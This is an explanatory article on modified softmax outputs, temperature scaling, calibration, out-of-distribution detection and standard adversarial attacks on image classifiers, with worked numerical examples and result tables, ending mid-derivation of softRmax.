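# Modified softmax outputs, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial robustness

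## Softmax, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples

Most neural classifiers use the softmax function to turn raw scores into probabilities. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses computes one score per class. Softmax converts the three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. The largest number is often too high. The network can assign 99% to "cat" for a photograph of a bridge, or 99% to the wrong animal after someone has changed the picture too slightly for any viewer to notice.

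Researchers have proposed several changes to the output function that make a classifier's probabilities less confident. The simplest divides all scores by a constant, the temperature, before softmax. Others replace the exponential inside softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, proposed one such replacement, softRmax, and argued that its lower confidence far from the training data also helps protect a network against deliberately altered inputs. The second benefit does not obviously follow from the first, because these inputs do their damage by changing the predicted label, and a network can become less confident without predicting a different label.

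### From logits to probabilities

Researchers call the raw scores logits. For K classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, softmax gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives them logits of 5, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The classifier's label is the first class, and its confidence is that class's probability, 0.946. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 105, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the first class is the true one, the margin here is 3. A negative margin means the classifier's label is wrong.

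Plenty of other functions would produce positive numbers that add up to 1. Cho (2025), in *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax*, gives two reasons for preferring exponentials. Softmax falls out of a maximum-entropy argument, in which one looks for the distribution that favours high scores while staying as spread out as possible. His favourite reason, though, is the simple signal that it provides for learning. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

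$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.055 if the first class is correct and 3.055 if the second is. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the correct class's logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other class $i$. If the first class is correct, the derivatives are 0.053, −0.047 and −0.006, so training raises the first logit and lowers the other two, by amounts that shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1.

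Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) shows how far trained networks depart from this in practice. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, and a large network has plenty of capacity to do so. Guo and colleagues saw the effect in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy, while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%.

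A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. A bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7 has a gap of 0.2. A classifier that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Calibration is also measured over a particular population of inputs, so good calibration on ordinary test photographs does not guarantee good calibration on other kinds of input.

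### Three kinds of difficult input

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained networks on one image set and measured their confidence on others, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained only on handwritten digits. None of that network's labels is right for a shirt, so accuracy is meaningless, and the best outcome is low confidence or a refusal to classify. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the largest softmax probability as a score for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

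A tail input is geometrically far from most of the training data. Wang and Loog study such inputs by letting the norm of the input, its distance from the origin, grow without limit. Images cannot grow this way because their pixel values are bounded. With values between 0 and 1, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, has a Euclidean norm of at most about 55. Hein and colleagues likewise note that their theorem about very large inputs does not directly apply to images. This also qualifies the common statement, repeated most recently in *VOLTA* (2026), that softmax confidence can become arbitrarily high on out-of-distribution inputs. The theorem establishes this only for inputs that can grow without bound, so confidence on unfamiliar real images has to be measured.

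The third kind starts from an ordinary input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a simple optimisation procedure could find imperceptibly small changes to a correctly classified image that made the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein (2020) give the current definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given a correctly classified input $x$, a distance measure and a limit ε, the attacker may submit any valid input within distance ε of $x$. That input is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it.

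*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares three common distances between an original image and its altered version. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Most of the attacks below limit the L∞ distance to ε, so every pixel can change by up to that amount. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests small values of ε: 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, or two, four and eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

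An adversarial example need not be far from the training data. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets a 32-by-32 colour image move by at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance, while the image's norm can be as large as 55. Adversarial examples may still be unusual in subtler ways. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. But their norms are not unusual, so a rule that lowers confidence only at great distances is unlikely to affect them.

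*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change can alter the predicted label. Suppose that the margin between two classes is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, that the weights have an average size of 0.05, and that the margin for some image is 3. Now shift every pixel by 8/255, up or down, whichever lowers the margin. Each shift lowers it by about 0.0016 on average, so together they lower it by about 4.8, to −1.8, and the label changes. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the margin by about 0.09. The effect of the worst-case change grows with the number of pixels, even when the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

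Their experiments supported this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a one-step attack with ε = 0.25 made one network mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, ten classes of small photographs, another network mislabelled 87.15% at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6%. Overconfidence therefore occurs on adversarial examples as well as far from the data, which is presumably part of the appeal of a single remedy for both. Hein and colleagues nonetheless call adversarial examples a "related but different problem". They also built a hybrid case by slightly altering an image of pure noise to raise the network's confidence. The change is small, but the image is nowhere near the training data.

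### The standard attacks

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Anyone can check an example that an attack finds, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat attacks as giving only an upper bound on robustness. Papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which the attack found no adversarial example.

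An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label chosen in advance. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs, or a substitute network. Using a substitute works because adversarial examples built against one network often cause errors in another.

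The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x, y)\big).$$

The targeted version puts the target class in place of $y$ and steps the other way, to lower that class's loss.

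*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a gradient step at a smaller size and clips the pixels back to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points inside the permitted region. The runs ended at similar loss values, which they took as evidence that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. They also trained networks on the altered images that PGD produces, a defence called adversarial training. In 2020, Croce and Hein still counted it among the few defences that nobody had broken.

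FGSM, BIM and PGD normally increase the cross-entropy loss, which is computed from the softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits instead. It searches for a small change to the input that raises the target class's logit above all the others. A parameter, κ, can require the target's logit to lead by a set amount, which produces high-confidence mistakes. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions for this search, and cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended, performed worst. Other attacks have since used an untargeted version called the "CW loss", which is the negative of the logit margin. For logits 5, 2 and 0 with the first class correct, this loss is −3.

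The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), works without gradients or probabilities. It starts from an input that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. On CIFAR-10 it found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a median squared size of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ against 7.5 × 10⁻⁶.

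AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks so that nobody has to tune one by hand: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a further white-box attack called FAB, and the black-box Square Attack. One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

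where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For 5, 2 and 0 this is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiply all three logits by ten and DLR is still −0.6, while cross-entropy drops from 0.055 to about 10⁻¹³, although the label is the same. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

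### Label, confidence or search

Replacing softmax in a trained network with a more cautious function does not change any predicted label, provided the new function keeps the logits in the same order. Every adversarial example therefore remains one, even if FGSM succeeds less often. Such a function can change labels only if it is used in the loss during training, which leads to different weights and so a different decision boundary. Some images may then actually be further from the nearest misclassified input than before.

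The same label can come with a confidence of 0.95 or 0.6. This difference matters to anyone who wants calibrated probabilities or plans to reject low-confidence answers, but changing the confidence alone does not correct a wrong label.

Then there is the attack's search. The gradient that FGSM, BIM and PGD follow passes through the output function. Croce and Hein write it as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i,$$

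and every term carries a factor that softmax supplies. Replace softmax and the factors change, so the attack may take different steps or stall altogether while the adversarial examples stay where they were, a state known as gradient masking. A lower success rate for FGSM cannot by itself tell a better boundary from a misled search. Attacking the same network through its logits, or through its labels alone, is a way to find out.

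## What temperature scaling changes and what it leaves alone

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number, T, before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, which gave the first of the logits 5, 2 and 0 a probability of 0.946. With T = 5 the scaled logits are 1, 0.4 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. Larger values of T push all three towards 1/3. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities, so at T = 0.5 the first class gets 0.997. No fixed T can keep confidence low if the gaps between logits grow without limit.

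A served temperature divides a finished network's logits before the softmax and leaves the weights unchanged. A training temperature is part of the loss while the network learns, so it can change the weights and therefore the predicted labels. Language models also have a sampling temperature, which changes their output because the program draws each next token at random from the rescaled probabilities.

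### Why the label survives

If two classes a and b have logits $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$ because T is positive. The exponential function is increasing, so $e^{z_a/T} > e^{z_b/T}$, and dividing both sides by the same sum gives $p_a > p_b$. All K classes therefore keep their order for every input and every positive T, and the class with the largest logit still has the largest probability.

In an adversarial example, some wrong class has a larger logit than the true class. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T preserves their order, so the predicted label stays the same. With fixed weights, changing the temperature at inference therefore neither removes these adversarial examples nor creates new ones.

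Temperature scaling does not change how far an input is from the decision boundary, as the linear model from the discussion of FGSM shows. The model's margin was 3, and its 3,072 weights had an average size of 0.05, for a total of 153.6. Shifting every pixel in the worst direction reduces the margin to zero once the shift reaches 3/153.6, or 0.0195, which is about 5/255. At T = 5, the margin and the weights are both divided by 5, so the margin is 0.6 and the weights total 30.72. The required shift is 0.6/30.72, which is still 0.0195.

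The proof requires all classes of a given input to share one temperature, but that temperature can vary between inputs. A method that picks a new T for each image therefore also preserves the labels. Separate temperatures for each class can change the label. For example, dividing logits of 5 and 4 by 5 and 2 respectively gives 1 and 2, so the second class becomes the prediction.

### Calibration with a single number

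Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017 to correct the overconfidence they had measured, and it is still the usual starting point for calibration. The method takes a trained network and picks the temperature T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a validation set, meaning labelled examples that the network did not train on.

Writing β for 1/T makes it clear what this choice does. The loss on one example is $-\beta z_y + \log \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to β is

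$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j z_j - z_y.$$

At the best temperature, the true class's logit equals, on average over the validation set, the logit expected under the network's own probabilities. In an overconfident network, the true class's logit is on average lower than expected, so fitting raises T.

Suppose a two-class network gives every image logits of 4 and 0 and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence at T = 1 is 0.982. The best temperature lowers this to 0.8, which requires 4/T = log(0.8/0.2), so T is about 2.89. Accuracy remains 80%. The same temperature would give an image with logits of 2 and 0 a confidence of 0.67, whether the network is right on 60% of such images or on 90%. A single temperature can therefore correct average overconfidence without correcting errors that differ between groups of images.

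Recent measurements show both the benefit and this limit. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared networks without scaling, with one fitted temperature, and with their method SMART, which computes a temperature for each image. The figures are expected calibration errors in percent. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

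| Images and network | No scaling | One fitted T | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34 | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.53 | 5.61 | 1.37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.48 |

SMART looks at one feature of each image, the gap between its largest and second-largest logits. This equals the logit margin whenever the label is right. A tiny network with 49 parameters turns the gap into a temperature. The gap is a sensible input because it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. To reach confidence c, the terms $e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}$ of the other classes must add up to 1/c − 1. If the gap is m, the largest of those K − 1 terms is $e^{-m/T}$, so the sum lies between $e^{-m/T}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m/T}$. For c above 1/2 this gives

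$$\frac{m}{\log\frac{(K-1)\,c}{1-c}} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{\log\frac{c}{1-c}}.$$

For logits 5, 2 and 0 and a target top probability of 0.8, the gap between the two largest logits limits the temperature T to between 1.44 and 2.16. The exact value is about 1.80. Knowing only the largest logit would not rule out any temperature.

SMART is also fitted to a smoothed version of calibration error instead of cross-entropy. Guo, Tao and colleagues made this change because, when they trained SMART with cross-entropy on ImageNet, the loss fell by 15% between the 30th and 80th passes through the data while calibration error rose by 8%. In a separate comparison on ViT-B/16, calibration error was 3.73% for one temperature fitted with cross-entropy, 3.62% for SMART with cross-entropy, 3.08% for one temperature with the new objective, and 0.48% for SMART with the new objective. The comparison favours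 methods fitted with the new objective, because it closely resembles the measure used to score them. The researchers do not claim that SMART is best by every measure of probabilities.

Temperature scaling changes the gap between an image's top two logits but not the image's distance from the decision boundary. One experiment used Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 to estimate the smallest change that takes each image to the boundary. Across images, the size of that change had a correlation of 0.68 with the logit gap, so images with a large gap tend to be harder to attack. Dividing every gap by 5 leaves both the correlation and each image's distance from the boundary the same. The gap is also an imperfect guide to which images are fragile, since it accounts for only about 46% of the variation in distance.

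### Maps that bend and maps with limits

Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, use one map for all images but let it bend. They apply an increasing function g to each logit before softmax. If the slope of g always lies between 0 and 1, the logits keep their order and no gap between two of them grows. The paper proves that softmax then moves probability from the classes above some cutoff to the classes below it. Confidence cannot rise, and neither can entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fall. Temperature scaling with T above 1 is the special case in which the slope is 1/T everywhere. (The paper itself multiplies by T, so there the values below 1 do the flattening.)

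Their preferred version first fits an ordinary temperature and then lets the slope fall further as the logit rises:

$$g'(z) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{a(z-b)}},$$

where the validation data determine a > 0 and b. Low logits get nearly the ordinary treatment, and high ones get squeezed harder. On CIFAR-100, with five network designs, the bent map had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling every time. It did make the networks slightly more underconfident.

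Another way to limit confidence is to cap it. Softmax at temperature T gives the set of probabilities that maximises $\sum_i p_i z_i + T\,H(p)$, where H is the entropy. *Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem but keeps every probability between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 0.04 and 0.75, and T = 1, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. The method learns both limits from validation data, and the paper reports lower calibration errors on four datasets.

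Hard limits on the output probabilities preserve the label unless the top class ties with another, which can happen when the upper limit is 1/2 or less. For example, with a limit of 0.45, logits of 5, 4 and 0 become probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Atarashi and colleagues found such ties rare, and breaking them by the original logits restores the original label.

### How a temperature can reorder inputs

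A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score, such as the model's confidence, and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Only the ranking of inputs by score matters, because halving both the scores and the threshold would leave the same inputs accepted. Temperature scaling can change this ranking, even though it preserves the ranking of classes within each input.

A network that sorts pictures into dogs, cats and trucks might give a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for dog, 7 for cat and −8 for truck, because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like trucks. It might give an unfamiliar picture 5, 0 and 0. At T = 1, the dog has a confidence of 0.953 and the unfamiliar picture 0.987, so no threshold can accept the dog and reject the unfamiliar picture. At T = 10, the confidences are 0.525 and 0.452, and any threshold between them separates the two. The order switches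 at a temperature of about 2.9. With only two classes it could never switch, because confidence at a given temperature would depend only on the gap between the two logits.

What happens at very high temperatures follows from a short calculation. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term gives

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}}.$$

When T is large the exponents are close to 0, and $e^{-u}$ is approximately 1 − u. The sum is then about $K - K(z_{\max}-\bar z)/T$, where $\bar z$ is the mean of all K logits, and so

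$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right).$$

Since K and T are the same for every input, a high temperature ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the mean. This difference is 10 − 3 = 7 for the dog and 5 − 1.67 = 3.33 for the unfamiliar picture, so the dog ranks higher. A low temperature ranks inputs mostly by how far the top logit exceeds the second-highest. The unfamiliar picture then ranks higher, because its gap is 5 and the dog's is 3.

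A temperature that suits detection can be useless for calibration. At T = 1,000, the two confidences are 0.3357 and 0.3344, so the dog still ranks first, but these values don't measure how often the network is right.

Lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs is also not enough to improve detection. Qian and colleagues tested their maps on pictures of house numbers and classrooms. Their preferred map raised the entropy of the house-number pictures more than temperature scaling did, but detected them no better. Detection improves only if uncertainty rises more for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. The constraint on the slope was still useful, because without it one map lowered the entropy of 57.5% of the house-number pictures on the Inception network and detected them slightly less well than the unmodified network did.

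### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built a detector on this reordering. Their method, ODIN, takes a network trained at T = 1 and serves it at a much higher temperature, usually 1,000. It also nudges each image before scoring it:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\big).$$

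ODIN changes the image with a small step that works like FGSM in reverse, raising the probability of whichever class is already on top. Familiar images tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same confidence, so the step raised the familiar images' scores more. ODIN then compares the changed image's confidence with a threshold, but takes the label from the original image. An attacker could also use a step this small to raise a detector's score.

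Liang and colleagues explain the effect of temperature much as in the dog example. They found that the top logit's average lead over the others, and the spread among those other logits, were both larger for familiar images. A larger lead raises the softmax score, but for a given lead, a wider spread lowers it. The effect of the spread fades as T grows. They saw little further change above a temperature of about 100, and proved that the error rate approaches a constant as T increases.

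The main measure was the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The figures below are for a 100-layer DenseNet, a type of convolutional network. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The baseline score is the largest softmax probability at T = 1.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN |
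|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |

These numbers generally combine the effects of the temperature and the input step. The two can be separated for cropped pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, where the best step size was zero and the whole improvement came from the temperature. Wrong acceptances fell from 39.3% to 8.7% on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 35.0% to 21.8% on a Wide ResNet. A served temperature can therefore make a real difference to detection on its own, though how much depends on the images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained hard to tell apart, and ODIN gained almost nothing when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set.

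ODIN also had an advantage in these tests because Liang and colleagues chose its temperature and step size using 1,000 images from the dataset they wanted to detect. They argued that this hardly mattered, because settings tuned on one unfamiliar dataset also worked well on others. But someone deploying a classifier may have no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

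*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested ODIN without tuning it on unfamiliar images, fixing T at 1,000 and choosing the step size from familiar images alone. On CIFAR-100, this version still comfortably beat the plain softmax score. On CIFAR-10 it sometimes did worse, wrongly accepting 52.2% of the cropped TinyImageNet pictures, compared with 50.0% for plain softmax. It also accepted 48.1% of the resized TinyImageNet pictures, while an ODIN tuned on unfamiliar images accepted 7.6%.

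Their own proposal replaces the fixed temperature with a number that the network learns to compute from each image. The logit for class i becomes a quotient,

$$z_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)},$$

where g(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all classes. The idea comes from conditional probability. An ordinary classifier reports the probability of "dog" given that the image belongs to a known class at all. If an image has a 0.1 chance of belonging to any known class and a 0.09 chance of being a dog, the conditional probability is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which looks confident. Hsu and colleagues hoped that h would learn to behave like the 0.09 and g like the 0.1. To detect unfamiliar images they drop the division and use the largest h, or g itself, as the score.

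The loss does not force the two parts to take on these meanings, but detection improved greatly. When h measured the cosine similarity between an image's features and each class, and the input step was retuned, wrong acceptances of cropped TinyImageNet pictures fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 12.2% on CIFAR-100. Unlike ODIN, this method changes training, so the proof that labels stay the same does not apply to it. The DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 77.0% to 75.9%.

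Hsu and colleagues also tested larger images, separating changes of style from new classes. They trained the classifier on ordinary photographs of 173 classes. When the unfamiliar images were sketches of those classes, the new method had an 84.5% chance of scoring a familiar image above an unfamiliar one, compared with 75.5% for plain softmax. When they were ordinary photographs of new classes, the chance was 69.8% for the new method and 75.1% for plain softmax. The new method was therefore better at detecting a change of style than a new kind of object, though many users would want it to detect new objects.

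Adaptive temperature scaling, which Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, presented in 2024, needs neither retraining nor unfamiliar examples. It records the average activation in each of many layers and checks how unusual that value is compared with the training images. The result for layer l is a p-value, $p_l$, which is small when the activation is unusually high or low. The temperature is

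$$T(x) = -2\sum_{l} \log p_l(x).$$

If two layers both have a p-value of 0.5, the temperature T is 2.8. If both have 0.01, T rises to 18.4, which lowers the confidence. In tests on a ResNet18 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and eight unfamiliar datasets, setting T this way cut the average rate of wrong acceptances from 78.5% to 31.2% for the plain softmax score, and from 54.3% to 36.7% for ODIN. It made both scores worse on Places365, a set of scenes that partly overlaps with the CIFAR classes.

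Most of that gain comes from information that the logits do not contain. When Krumpl and colleagues used only T(x) as the score, wrong acceptances averaged 40.5%, already far below plain softmax. The temperature in this method is mainly a convenient way to include evidence from the inner layers in the output.

In their ImageNet comparison, ODIN wrongly accepted 49.7% of images, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. Plain softmax accepted 66.5%, and ASH-B, a method that thins out the network's activations, accepted 34.1%. Adaptive temperatures lowered ODIN's rate to 40.8% but ASH-B's only to 33.4%. Among methods that only reshape the final logits, temperature has proved harder to improve on. In the 2025 tests by Qian and colleagues, no bent map detected unfamiliar images clearly better than a single fitted T.

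## Confidence far from the training data: exponential and polynomial outputs

A fixed temperature cannot keep confidence low if the gaps between logits keep growing. Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks the gaps do keep growing as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative. The result applies to many image classifiers, because the proof also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

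### Confidence along a ray

A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, in which case it passes its weighted sum along unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and in each region the logits are

$$z(x) = Vx + c,$$

with a matrix V and a vector c that belong to that region.

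Now multiply an input x by a growing number a. The points ax lie on a ray from the origin. The ray can pass from one region to another, but it can never return to a region it has left, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes i and j is

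$$z_i(ax) - z_j(ax) = a\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (c_i - c_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the i-th row of V. The class with the largest $v_i \cdot x$ gains on every other class in proportion to a, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Two classes can also tie for the largest $v_i \cdot x$, but only in a negligible set of directions, so the result holds for "almost" every ray. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies training and similarly shows that fully connected ReLU networks with very many parameters, trained by gradient descent, make predictions that become linear along any direction from the origin.

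Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. Suppose the two logits of a binary classifier are 2a and −a, so that their gap is 3a. At T = 10 the confidence is 0.57 for a = 1, 0.95 for a = 10, and within 10⁻¹³ of 1 for a = 100. Ordinary softmax already reaches 0.95 at a = 1. At T = 10, a must be ten times larger to reach any given confidence. Refusing to answer below some confidence threshold does not catch inputs with large a, because their confidence is high.

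The theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes excessive, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied the pixel values of uniform random noise images by the smallest number that brought confidence to 99.9%. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, so the researchers also clipped the values to between 0 and 1 and counted how many clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

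| Training images | Median multiplier | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

With a multiplier of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the noise values to the maximum, so the picture is nearly white with scattered darker specks. The theorem does not cover such bounded inputs, but scaling and clipping still produced valid images that the networks classified with unjustified confidence.

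Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the nearby variations of each image that the networks classified most confidently. The median multiplier rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, the share of overconfident images fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but was still 50.2% on SVHN. This training helps a great deal with images, but the networks still use ReLU, so a large enough multiplier still brings their confidence close to 100%.

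### Conservative classifiers

Wang and Loog call a classifier conservative if it falls back to guessing in the tail. For K classes, and ignoring differences in how common the classes are, they require

$$\lim_{\|x\|\to\infty} p_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

A ReLU network with a softmax output does the opposite on almost every ray.

The exponential in softmax is only half of the cause. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each training example $x_l$ adds a bump to the logits:

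$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from every training example all the bumps are close to 0, so the logits are nearly equal and ordinary softmax gives each class about 1/K. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)},$$

where α measures the largest difference between two classes' weights. With γ = 1, α = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough. Softmax becomes overconfident in the tail when its logits grow linearly, so a designer can change either the logits or the function that turns them into probabilities. Wang and Loog change the function.

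The argument starts with Bayes' rule in one dimension. If two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1, the probability of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This is 0.88 at x = 1 and differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 10. If each class instead has a Cauchy distribution with the same centre, the density is proportional to 1/(1 + d²) at distance d from the centre, so it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. The probability of the right-hand class is then 0.83 at x = 1, 0.60 at x = 10 and 0.51 at x = 100.

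Both models assign all three points to the right-hand class, but they differ in how much a distant point counts as evidence for that class. If the classes are Gaussian with equal variance, near-certainty at x = 10 is correct. But that point is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, and data gathered around −1 and 1 provide little evidence about the shape of the distribution that far out.

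Other densities that fall polynomially also work, as long as they fall at the same rate for every class. If one class's density fell as 1/x² and another's as 1/x⁴, the first class would receive all the probability in the tail.

Wang and Loog also showed that thin tails can distort a regression. The training and test points came from different regions, so they used a standard correction that weights each training point by the ratio of the test density to the training density. They added five outliers far out in the tail. With Gaussian density estimates, the outliers received such large weights that the fitted curve bent towards them. Student's t-distributions, a heavy-tailed family that includes the Cauchy, kept the weights small.

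### From softmax to softRmax

To apply this idea to neural networks, Wang and Loog first show that softmax is itself Bayes' rule with Gaussian classes. Treat the K logits as a point z in K-dimensional space. Let $e_i$ be the point with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and centre a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction on each $e_i$. The density of class i at z is proportional to $e^{-\|z-e_i\|^2/2}$. Expanding the square gives

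$$\|z-e_i\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2z_i + 1,$$

so the density is proportional to

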